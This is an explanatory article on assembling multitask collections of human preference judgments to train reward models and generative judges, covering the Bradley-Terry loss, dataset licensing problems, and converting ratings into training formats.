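# Building large multitask collections of human preference judgments for training reward models

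## What is a multitask collection of human judgments, and how does a reward model learn from it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model, usually a language model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, most often a single number, which should be higher for responses that people would like better. Developers use the scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses to one prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the language model.

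Reward models matter most where no program can check the answer. Software can check a sum, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that it cannot easily verify the pace or plot of a story. In such cases the standard has to come from people, and the reward model learns it from records of their judgments.

A multitask collection puts such records from many separate studies into one format so that a single model can train on all of them. A task here is one evaluation assignment with its own instructions and criteria, such as deciding whether a summary is faithful to its article. One dataset can yield several tasks. *Foundational Autoraters* (Vu, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) describes FLAMe, a collection of 5.3 million judgments across 102 tasks, assembled mostly at Google.

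### Why reuse old judgments?

Collecting new judgments takes a lot of labor. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, and their training set took "thousands of labeler hours" for that one task. Each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues needed more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions to produce about 40,000 comparisons, partly because three to five people judged each one and the science, coding and foreign-language portions required specialists.

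The companies that pay for these datasets never release many of them. For this reason, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) recruited over 13,500 volunteers to build an open one, described in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) argued that developers should share such data openly and keep it separate from commercial data. They reasoned that the usual worry about releasing models, that someone will misuse them, hardly applies to records of people's preferences.

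Many researchers who study translation, summarisation or dialogue have asked people to rate outputs for their own papers and published the ratings. Vu and colleagues spent three to four hours on each dataset to convert it to their format. This is much less work than thousands of hours of new labelling, but the old ratings measure whatever the original study asked people to judge.

### Pairwise and pointwise judgments

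Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty." In a pairwise judgment, a rater reads responses A and B and marks A as better. The resulting record, called a preference pair, consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. In a pointwise judgment, the rater reads A alone and gives it, say, 4 out of 5 for clarity.

Comparisons are often easier to make than ratings. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate. But a comparison carries no information about absolute quality, since the preferred response may have been compared with a very poor response. A rating places a response on a scale for a named attribute, but different raters can give the same response different scores. Kilcher and colleagues collected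 both kinds of judgment. Their volunteers ranked alternative replies, rated messages on five-point scales for attributes such as creativity, and ticked yes/no labels for problems such as hate speech.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models that output a number learn from preference pairs through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, then

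$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The training loss for one pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the verdict the human actually reached:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Say the model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a probability of about 0.73 of winning. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chose B, which had a probability of only about 0.27, the loss is about 1.31.

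| Preferred score minus rejected score | Probability of the human verdict | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus the probability in the middle column. This strength is high when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order (0.73 in the first row) and low when it already scores the preferred response 3 points higher (0.05).

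The model needs little alteration. Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already summarise and added one layer that outputs a single number, the score. When two responses' scores differ by 1, raters should choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues checked whether such predictions held. The predictions matched raters' choices very well for models trained only on judgments of helpfulness, and slightly less well for models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which were a little under-confident.

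The formula uses only differences between scores. Zhao proves that adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt therefore changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. A raw score of 5 thus does not mean "good", and a response that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another. Stiennon and colleagues set a zero point by shifting all scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

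The formula also doesn't allow for ties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the formula's limitations, along with assuming that preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C) and combining all qualities into one number. In practice, developers discard some judgments to fit the formula. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference and counted the rest equally, regardless of strength. Wang and colleagues published their ties but left them out of reward-model training.

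### From single datasets to many tasks

The early preference datasets each came from a single project. Stiennon and colleagues collected theirs on summaries of Reddit posts, yet the larger of the two reward models they tested on news summaries matched human raters' judgments 66.5% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. They suggested that training a model to predict feedback "across many tasks" might make each label more useful.

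Bai and colleagues moved to open-ended conversation. The core of their dataset, HH-RLHF, has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from red-teaming, in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one. A reward model trained mainly on one of these qualities did much worse than chance on the other, whereas a model trained on a mixture learned both. They also added the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues and found no loss of accuracy on either conversations or summaries. This small experiment supported pooling, though it combined only a few sources. OpenAssistant followed in 2023 with 461,292 ratings of messages in 35 languages.

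Vu and colleagues describe earlier automatic metrics, some from 2020, that other researchers built by fine-tuning language models on human ratings of machine translation, and later of summarisation and question answering. Each metric served only one task, so a new task required a new metric.

The idea of training one model on many tasks came from elsewhere in language processing. Google's T5 (2019) treated every task as turning input text into output text, so one model with one loss could handle both translation and question answering. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used that approach to test whether training on many tasks improves performance on new ones. To avoid building a large set of tasks from scratch, they rewrote 62 existing datasets as written instructions, sorted them into 12 clusters by type, and tested their model, FLAN,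 on clusters it had never trained on. They then held out three clusters and added the others to training one at a time. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose and had not levelled off at seven training clusters; only the sentiment-analysis cluster added almost nothing. Training on bare inputs and outputs, without instructions, gave substantially worse results, so the variety of data alone did not explain the gain.

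The same training helped models of 68 and 137 billion parameters on unseen tasks but hurt those of 8 billion and below, possibly because the training tasks used up all their capacity. However, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) reported the benefit at 11 billion parameters with a different architecture. Its model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. So there is no fixed threshold, though a small model may well gain less from a wide mixture.

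FLAMe applies this idea to judging. Vu and colleagues treated each kind of quality assessment as a task with written instructions, and fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter language model on all 102 tasks at once. FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general by training on many specific tasks, so a model might learn to judge in the same way.

### Scalar reward models and generative judges

This training produces a generative judge, a language model that gives its verdict as text. Vu and colleagues call it an autorater. In one FLAMe example, the input contains a news article about the sale of a Henry Moore sculpture, a one-line summary, and the question of whether the article supports everything in the summary. The target output is "No", followed by the explanation that the article never mentions the concrete plinth that the figure sits on in the summary.

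The loss is the standard one for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target text. In a pairwise task, if the right output is the single letter "A" and the model gives it a probability of 0.73, the loss is again 0.31. The probability now comes from the model's prediction of the next word, with both responses in its input, rather than from the difference between two separate scores. Because the target can be any text, the same loss also works for a rating of 4, a "No" or a paragraph of criticism.

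That difference determines which published data a project can use. The Bradley-Terry loss needs two responses to the same prompt and a winner. A yes/no verdict on one summary provides no second score to subtract. Ratings can be converted into pairs only if two responses to the same prompt received different ratings. By Vu and colleagues' count, 38.8% of the judgments in FLAMe are pairwise, 34.9% are classifications such as the yes/no question above, 13.3% are pointwise ratings and 13.0% call for free text. A project that trains only on pairs would have to convert or discard more than three million of the 5.3 million judgments.

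The restriction comes from the loss, so a scalar model trained with a different loss can avoid it. Böhm and others, cited by Stiennon and colleagues, learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. This is straightforward when there is only one scale. A collection of a hundred tasks might include both a seven-point score for coverage and a yes/no label for factual support, and a single output number cannot easily represent both because they have no common unit. A generative judge is told in its instructions which scale applies. It also doesn't need several kinds of judgment to learn from. *IRPM* (2026) uses only preference pairs to train a judge that writes a critique and then a score for one response.

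The word "pointwise" causes some confusion because many papers use it to describe the model rather than the data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers a conversational system in production, describes a "pointwise" reward model that scores each response separately and a "pairwise" one that compares two responses and picks the better one. Both models learn from preference pairs. The system uses the pointwise model's scores to guide reinforcement learning and uses both models to estimate win rates.

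Generative reward models are more flexible than Bradley-Terry models but take more computation to run. Wang and colleagues trained both types on *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Their best generative model scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, and 75.1% on JudgeBench, a test of judges. Their best Bradley-Terry model scored 82.4% and 73.7%. These small gaps are weak evidence for writing a critique first, because the two types started from different base models. The generative method had failed with the base model used for Bradley-Terry. The difference in computation is much clearer. A generative judge may write hundreds of words, while a scalar model does about as much work as producing one. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single verdict takes a generative judge more than a hundred times as much computation, which makes such judges far less practical for RLHF. Their scores also tend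 to be coarser. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that they typically give yes/no verdicts or scores on a short scale, while a scalar model can register finer differences. Recent work such as *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines the two types.

### The bet on scale and diversity

Pooled judgments vary in quality. Vu and colleagues knew this, but hypothesized that a large and varied collection would let a model learn "robust, generalized patterns of human judgment" and limit the harm from noisy labels. Bai and colleagues had similarly chosen not to filter workers by label quality, hoping that diversity and the wisdom of the crowd would serve as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They later found that their own researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

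The reasoning is sound for random errors. Suppose people truly prefer A to B 80% of the time, and careless clicks reverse one label in five regardless of content. A then wins 68% of the recorded comparisons (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A's lead is smaller, but with enough data the model still learns to rank A above B.

Errors that raters share do not cancel out in this way. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, presumably because few people clicked on them. More labels from the same workers would reinforce that preference in the reward model. For errors like this, the hypothesis depends on the collection being diverse enough to include another task whose raters did check claims against a source, so that their labels counteract the error.

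## Which published judgments may be reused under their licences?

A varied collection needs datasets from many owners, and even one preference record can involve several. Suppose someone asks a chat service a question, two companies' models answer it, a paid worker marks one answer as better, and a university publishes 50,000 such records. The person who asked may hold copyright in the question if it is long and original enough. Each company's terms of service limit what its customers may do with the answers. The worker's contract normally passes any rights in the judgment to the employer. The university may have rights in the compilation. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *The Data Provenance Initiative* that US copyright can protect a dataset as a compilation, while the EU has a separate right for the makers of databases.

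A dataset's licence covers only the rights that its publisher holds. Even if a university permits any use of its preference records, the terms of the companies whose chat models wrote the answers may still restrict those answers, and the people who wrote the prompts may not have agreed to anything. Anyone reusing the records therefore has to find out where each part came from, as well as read the dataset's licence.

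### What the common licences allow

Most licensed datasets carry one of a few standard licences.

| Licence | Commercial use | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Yes | None: the owner gives up all rights, as far as the law allows |
| MIT | Yes | Keep the copyright notice and licence text with every copy |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | As for MIT, and mark any changed files; also grants patent rights |
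| ODC-BY | Yes | Credit the source; covers the database but not rights in its individual items |
| CC-BY-4.0 | Yes | Credit the creator, link to the licence and indicate changes |
| CC-BY-SA-4.0 | Yes | As for CC-BY, and share adapted versions under the same licence |
| CC-BY-NC-4.0 | No | As for CC-BY |

All of these except the last two are permissive. CC-BY-SA allows commercial use, but it is a "share-alike" licence, and a collection that combines two datasets with different share-alike licences may be unable to satisfy both. CC-BY-SA was the most common licence in an audit of 1,858 datasets by Mahari and colleagues, at 15.7%. OpenAI's terms of use came second at 12.3%, ahead of CC-BY-4.0 at 11.6%.

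### FLAMe's rule, and a source that breaks it

For FLAMe, Vu and colleagues accepted only public datasets with permissive licences and human labels, so that other researchers could obtain the same data and reproduce the work. They excluded labels written by models such as GPT-4 because these can be inaccurate and can pass on the model's biases, and because the terms of companies such as OpenAI and Google forbid customers to use a model's output to develop competing models.

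The rule keeps model output out of the labels but allows it in the responses, since models wrote most of the responses that the raters judged. A judge trained on such data learns to produce the human verdict on a response, not to imitate the model that wrote it. But the 2023 OpenAI terms that Mahari and colleagues quote bar the use of output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", wherever the output appears in a training example.

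At least one of FLAMe's sources also fails the licence test. Three of its tasks come from BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University that Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) released in *BeaverTails* under CC-BY-NC-4.0, which bars commercial use. The dataset's origins are also complicated. Many of its prompts came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and its responses came from Alpaca-7B, a model whose own training data came partly from a commercial API. More than 70 crowdworkers supplied the labels.

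HH-RLHF, another FLAMe source, is a much simpler case because Anthropic controlled most of the process. It ran the models, paid the workers and published the comparisons. Wang and colleagues describe both HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant as permissively licensed, under MIT or Apache 2.0. The first HelpSteer dataset, also in FLAMe, is licensed under CC-BY-4.0.

BeaverTails' non-commercial licence probably did not matter for a research project, but it means that the description of FLAMe as trained "exclusively on permissively licensed data" is not strictly accurate. A company that used the same datasets in a product would be bound by the restriction. Removing BeaverTails would make the collection less varied, because it supplies two of the four datasets that Vu and colleagues list under safety, and the other two both come from Anthropic.

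Vu and colleagues promised to publish the whole collection, but it is unclear whether they did. Publication requires permission to redistribute every source, which is separate from permission to train on it. They could not have put one permissive licence on the whole collection, because the BeaverTails portion would have remained non-commercial.

### How often licence labels are wrong

A curator who sorts datasets by the licence shown on a hosting site will make many mistakes. Mahari and colleagues measured how many by tracing 44 popular fine-tuning collections back to their 1,858 component datasets. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence statement they could find, then looked for one that the creators had applied to the data, not just the accompanying code. If a dataset had several licences, they classified it by the strictest.

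The annotators found no licence for about 31% of the datasets, while the hosting sites listed none for 69% on Hugging Face, 70% on Papers with Code and 72% on GitHub. The sites' labels were too permissive in 27%, 16% and 29% of cases respectively. These last figures include datasets that have restrictions but no licence listed on the site.

Wrongly labelling a dataset as open to commercial use is more dangerous than leaving the label blank, because a cautious developer will at least investigate a blank. Hugging Face labelled 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use, and the annotators' findings for that group follow.

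| What the annotators found | Datasets | Share of the 462 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 176 | 38% |
| No licence from the creators | 164 | 35% |
| Non-commercial or academic use only | 122 | 26% |

Some of the 122 may arise because Mahari and colleagues counted OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence, which they acknowledge is disputed. Others arose because people who uploaded datasets often copied the licence from a GitHub repository without noticing that it applied only to the code.

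Restrictions also tend to disappear as people repackage data and build on it. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) compares the licences of datasets with those of the applications ultimately built from them. Permissive licences survived in 95.1% of cases, while every category of licence with stronger obligations survived in fewer than 7%. The high figure may only reflect developers choosing permissive licences out of habit, but the low one is stronger evidence that obligations are being dropped. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, similarly found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms. A permissive label on a repackaged dataset is therefore weak evidence that the original terms were permissive, and a curator should check the original release.

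### Tracing everything behind a dataset

Going back one step may not be enough, since the original release may itself rest on other datasets and models. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, built an AI agent that searches the web for everything used to make a dataset, then for everything used to make those things, and so on. It scores each item on up to 14 legal criteria, from 1 for the highest risk to 5 for the lowest. The score for the dataset as a whole is

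$$R_{\text{agg}} = \sum_c w_c \min_d R_c(d)$$

where $R_c(d)$ is the score of item $d$ on criterion $c$, and $w_c$ is the weight of that criterion. The minimum runs over the dataset and everything behind it. Suppose a dataset scores 5 for the risk of disputes over outputs, but the model that wrote its labels scores 1. The formula uses the 1, however many safe sources the dataset also has.

UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with ratings by GPT-4, carries an MIT licence and, considered without its sources, falls into a low-risk class that allows commercial use. But its sources include GPT-4 and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and these move it into a high-risk class that Kim and colleagues consider unsuitable even for internal use. Of 2,852 datasets that appeared to allow commercial use under their own licences, only 605 (21%) still did after their sources were traced.

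That 21% reflects a cautious policy as much as the state of the law. One risky item rules out a whole dataset, and the method treats vaguely described web text as crawled copyrighted material. Almost every large language model learned from crawled text, so a developer who fine-tunes one into a reward model has already accepted much of this risk. The GPT-4 finding is more useful for choosing preference data, because a curator can avoid GPT-4 labels. The tracing was also incomplete. In a comparison with human experts, the agent missed up to 19% of important dependencies, while the experts missed more than 35%.

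A dataset may be correctly labelled with a permissive licence but lack the required licence text or copyright notice. MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who passes on a copy to include the licence text and any copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 1,015 datasets labelled with these two licences or the similar BSD-3-Clause. Only 3.5% included the full licence text, and only 2.3% included both the text and a copyright notice. The licence text contains the permission and its conditions, so the legal position is ambiguous when it is missing.

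A missing licence notice seems less serious than a removed non-commercial clause, because an owner who selected "MIT" from a menu presumably meant to allow reuse. But a curator cannot preserve a notice that the owner never wrote, and a large collection would have this problem hundreds of times.

### What a strict rule leaves out

Using only permissively licensed data also changes what a collection contains. In the audit by Mahari and colleagues, datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use covered an average of 3.4 types of task each, compared with 1.7 for commercially usable ones. Creative writing, brainstorming, explanation, and logic and mathematics were among the most restricted categories, while translation and classification had few restrictions. Of the restricted datasets, 45.5% were machine-generated, compared with 12.8% of the commercially usable ones. Much of the machine-generated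 text in the restricted datasets came from companies' APIs, whose terms restricted its use.

The audit covered fine-tuning data of all kinds, so the proportions may differ for human judgments. Still, the pattern is awkward for reward models, which are most useful for open-ended writing that software cannot check. Vu and colleagues reported no comparison with a judge that was also trained on restricted data, so the effect of their rule on accuracy is unknown.

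Non-commercial and academic-only terms also became more common, applying to 61% of the datasets released in 2023, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years.

### Collecting data with clear rights

One way to avoid these problems is to control the source of every part of a dataset from the start. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA did this for HelpSteer3-Preference.

NVIDIA took the coding and foreign-language prompts from ShareGPT, a set of conversations volunteered by ChatGPT users and labelled CC0. The general and scientific prompts came from WildChat-1M, a larger set under ODC-BY. NVIDIA generated new responses with 17 models whose terms allow commercial use, including versions of Gemma, Phi, Granite and its own Nemotron. For two of the models, Codestral 22B and Mistral Large 2, it signed a contract with their developer, Mistral, that let it use the responses and release them under a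 commercially permissive licence.

Many prompts were the latest message in a longer conversation whose earlier replies came from ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues replaced those replies with text from their permitted models, and annotators saw only the replacements. People supplied all the preference labels and were not allowed to use language models to help. NVIDIA could then release the dataset under CC-BY-4.0 with no ChatGPT output in the responses, labels or context.

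Permission for reuse is least well documented for the prompts, and is more complete for the responses. Many different people wrote the ShareGPT prompts, and a CC0 label can waive only the rights of the person who applied it. WildChat's ODC-BY licence covers the database but not rights in the individual messages. A lawsuit over a user's coding question is still unlikely.

This care also leaves HelpSteer3-Preference without responses from GPT-4 or Claude, which were among the strongest systems of the time. By contrast, UltraFeedback has labels from GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues warn that OpenAI's terms can limit the dataset's commercial use.

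### Aggregating 40 million pairs

Controlling every part of a dataset is feasible for 40,000 comparisons. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million for SynPref-40M from more than 40 public sources. They included a source only if its licence and terms permitted redistribution. They keep three files with the dataset: a licence file with the terms, an attribution file listing every source and its licence, and a usage file explaining what later users must do.

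These files address the attribution problem, which is easy to neglect in a large mixture. Mahari and colleagues found that developers often cite only the collection they downloaded, even when a component's licence requires credit to its own creators. Good records also help a curator find and remove a source if its owner objects. But they cannot correct a false licence given by an earlier source, and most of SynPref-40M came through Hugging Face, where the 2023 audit found many errors. Removing a dataset from the files also does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

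Model providers' terms are a larger issue for SynPref-40M than for HelpSteer3-Preference, because more than 99% of SynPref-40M's pairs contain prompts or responses generated by language models. Whether a pair is safe to use commercially can therefore depend on which model generated the text and on its provider's terms at the time.

Privacy law applies regardless of the licence. Liu and colleagues scanned SynPref-40M for personal information with a language model, which flagged 28,197 samples, about 0.07% of the total. Human checks of the two least sensitive levels of flagged samples found no genuine personal information. A second automated pass classified more than 93% of the remaining 4,739 samples as containing only indirect identifiers, such as ages or fictional usernames. That leaves perhaps a few hundred samples that may identify someone directly.

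### What remains legally unsettled

Courts have not settled when training on copyrighted material requires permission. In the US, the fair-use exception allows some unlicensed copying, but judges decide it case by case. In 2025 rulings, Meta won in *Kadrey v. Meta*, while Ross Intelligence lost to Thomson Reuters. The EU has no general fair-use rule, but it has an exception for data mining, with conditions such as lawful access to the material.

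Mahari and colleagues argue that fair use is a weaker defence for labelled datasets than for scraped books or web pages. Training a model on a novel puts the novel to a new purpose, but people make preference datasets for training, so a developer who trains on one without permission is using it for its original purpose. The argument is persuasive for written critiques and carefully selected prompts, but less clearly so for a bare verdict such as "A is better", which may contain too little expression for copyright to protect.

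Researchers also disagree about whether datasets with no licence may be reused. Mahari and colleagues reason that the creators of these datasets have imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat them as commercially usable, depending on the country and how much risk they will accept. Jewitt and colleagues point out that without a valid licence ordinary copyright applies, and only the owner may copy or distribute the work. The second reading is safer because the lack of a licence does not normally give permission, and the first reading fits badly with the argument that fair use is less likely to cover such datasets.

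Lawyers disagree about whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data. If it does, a share-alike or non-commercial clause could extend from a preference dataset to a reward model trained on it. The same question would then arise for a language model trained on the reward model's scores but not on the original judgments.

Provider terms are contracts, which bind the parties who agreed to them, and a researcher who downloads a published dataset may never have accepted OpenAI's terms. The person who generated and published the text may have breached them. Mahari and colleagues think a claim against the downloader would be harder to bring, but they do not rule out one based on unfair competition or indirect copyright liability. The copyright claim would depend on whether OpenAI owns copyright in its models' output. It is also unclear when a reward model "competes" with a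 chatbot. A model that only scores summaries might not, but one that a company uses to train its own general assistant would be much closer to what the terms forbid.

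## How are judgments from different studies turned into one training format?

Studies record human judgments in different formats. One may store them as scores from 1 to 7, another as responses marked "chosen" and "rejected", and a third as yes/no answers to a question that appears only in the paper's appendix. For FLAMe, Vu and colleagues converted each dataset by hand in five steps, which typically took three to four hours per dataset. At that rate, converting all 55 entries in their list of training data would take one person about 165 to 220 hours, or four to six working weeks.

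### FLAMe's five steps

Converting a study's judgments starts with reading the original study and asking its authors about anything unclear, because small ambiguities can reverse a label. On a scale from 1 to 5, 1 may be the best score or the worst, and an empty cell may mean that the rater found no error or that the rater wasn't asked to look for one. Vu and colleagues thank the creators of several datasets, including CommitPack (code changes) and RAGTruth (factual errors in model output), for answering such questions.

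Vu and colleagues next collected all the relevant files from Hugging Face, TensorFlow Datasets or the original authors' GitHub pages, then extracted the fields that contain human judgments. The extraction needs some care because a file can also contain automatic scores.

The fourth step is to define the task and write instructions for judging it. Vu and colleagues followed the instructions given to the original annotators where available. If annotators were told to judge only factual accuracy and ignore grammar, for example, new instructions to judge "overall quality" would pair their labels with a question they had not answered.

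Finally, a script writes every judgment as text in three blocks. Here is a short invented record:

```
INSTRUCTIONS:
title: How verbose is the response?
description: You will see a prompt and a response. Rate the
  length of the response from 0 (succinct) to 4 (verbose).
output_fields: rating

CONTEXT:
prompt: Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty.
response: Rain washes salt out of rocks, and rivers carry it
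  to the sea.

EVALUATION:
rating: 0
```

The first two blocks are the model's input, and the text under EVALUATION is the target it learns to produce. In a pairwise task, CONTEXT contains two responses and the target names the better one. Many published files list the preferred response first, so a curator should shuffle the order. Otherwise the model can get every answer right by always choosing the first response.

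Each training example also has to fit into the model's input. For FLAMe's models, the instructions, any source document and the responses share a context length of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. Shortening a long article to fit can make a correct label wrong. For example, a summary labeled as supported by the article may no longer be supported by the shortened text if the cut removes the one sentence that backed it up.

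### Five tasks from one dataset

The record above is modeled on HelpSteer, whose annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Vu and colleagues made each attribute a separate task. A script turns the verbosity record into a correctness record by changing only the instructions and the rating. Vu and colleagues also kept similar tasks from different datasets separate, so rating the coherence of chat responses and rating the coherence of news summaries are two tasks.

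HelpSteer contains 37,120 rated responses, according to *ORBIT* (2026), which uses the dataset to steer a model's style. Each response has five ratings, which makes about 186,000 judgments, but the information in them overlaps a good deal. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes the dataset's successor, reports a correlation between helpfulness and correctness of 0.85 in the original data and 0.94 in the new data. A model trained to predict both ratings therefore learns much the same thing from each. Verbosity ratings add more distinct information, since their correlation with helpfulness was only 0.26 in the original data and 0.06 in the new.

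*ORBIT* notes that the verbosity scale describes length, not quality. A conversion script that treated higher numbers as better would therefore teach the model to favour long answers.

The text format has no field for who gave the rating. *HelpSteer* (2023) used only annotators based in the US and warns that their ratings probably reflect what people there consider helpful. After conversion, a model cannot distinguish those ratings from anyone else's.

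### Turning ratings into preference pairs

To use ratings with the Bradley-Terry loss, a curator pairs two responses to the same prompt and marks the one with the higher rating as preferred. For example, if response A is rated 4 for helpfulness and response B is rated 2, A is marked as preferred.

Converting ratings into pairs by treating the higher-rated response as the winner assumes that all raters use the scale in the same way. If a strict rater gives response A a 3 and a generous rater gives response B a 4, B wins, even though both raters might have preferred A. When a dataset identifies its raters, a curator can avoid this problem by pairing only ratings from the same person.

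Correcting for how strictly each person rates does not remove all the noise from ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had art experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings, then built a ranking for each expert from each kind of judgment. Agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Strictness cannot explain the difference, because scoring every painting lower does not change their order.

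Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested the conversion on text. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons of the same responses independently, then checked whether the higher-rated response was also the one that people chose. The results for 500 human comparisons were:

| Ratings against direct comparison | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same verdict, including ties | 40.6% |
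| Ratings tied, comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| Ratings had a winner, comparison tied | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the mismatches involve ties. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one about 66% of the time. Some of the remaining conflict comes from people disagreeing with each other. In a separate check of direct comparisons, a fourth annotator matched the combined verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one of the two verdicts was a tie.

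*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a much closer match between ratings and preferences. The difference between two responses' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the direction and strength of the annotators' preference. But these annotators rated both responses and then compared them in the same assignment, which made it easy to be consistent. Ratings in old datasets were usually collected under less favourable conditions. Despite the close match, preferences derived from ratings were "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley-Terry models in early experiments.

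When two responses get equal ratings, neither wins, and the simplest option is to drop the pair. This would remove 40.8% of the comparisons in the human data from Bansal and colleagues, although people preferred one response in two-thirds of those pairs when they saw both. Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference in 45.5% of equally rated pairs, though their form did not let annotators declare a tie. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), which uses several votes per pair, counts a tie as half a vote for each response and discards only pairs whose votes split evenly. A generative judge can learn "equal" as a third answer.

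Some published preference pairs were built from tied scores. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 often gave the chosen and rejected responses identical scores. The finished pairs don't show these ties, so it is worth going back to the version with scores.

Conversion also discards how good the responses were and how far apart. Ratings of 1 and 2 yield the same kind of record as ratings of 4 and 5, or of 1 and 5. One way to keep the size of the gap is to multiply the loss by a weight $m$:

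$$\text{loss} = -m \ln \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Wang and colleagues set $m$ to 1 when annotators called a response slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. The model's score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 91.5 to 92.7. Their annotators stated the strength of each preference directly, so weights calculated from old ratings might help less.

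The choice between ratings and comparisons can also affect the finished model. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and had each select the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with a reference model's, they preferred the comparison-trained model's selections 45.1% of the time and the ratings-trained model's 39.2% of the time, against 33.9% for responses without selection. When people rated the responses instead, the two models did about equally well. The comparison data was also nearly twice as large, so these results are only weak evidence that comparisons make better training data.

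### Solutions, commits and entailment

Some of FLAMe's sources contain no verdict on a whole response, so Vu and colleagues had to infer one. In PRM800K, for example, people graded each step of model-written solutions to math problems. Vu and colleagues used this dataset to build pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. The natural way to do this is to count any solution with a wrong step as incorrect, which discards the position of the error. A solution that goes wrong in its last line then gets the same label as one that makes no sense from the start.

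Vu and colleagues took correct solutions from both people and models, but incorrect ones only from models. When a pair includes a human solution, the judge can pick the correct solution by recognising human writing, without checking the mathematics. Pairs in which models wrote both solutions avoid this shortcut.

Another option is to keep the step labels. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) did this with other mathematics datasets to train FARE, a family of generative judges from Salesforce. The input numbers the steps from 0, and the target is the number of the step with the error, or −1 if there is none. The 20-billion-parameter judge scored 84.4 on ProcessBench, which tests how well models find such errors, up from 73.9 for the model it was trained from. The whole training mixture contributed to that gain, but pairs of complete solutions alone would have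 included no examples of this task.

For code, Vu and colleagues used CommitPack, which comes from changes that programmers saved on GitHub. Each change, called a commit, includes the code from before and after. If the commit fixed a bug, the earlier version is treated as buggy and the later one as correct, and the judge learns to pick the later one. For example, a function that calculates an average might crash on an empty list. A programmer changes it to return 0 in that case and describes the change as "fix crash", so the judge learns to pick the version that returns 0.

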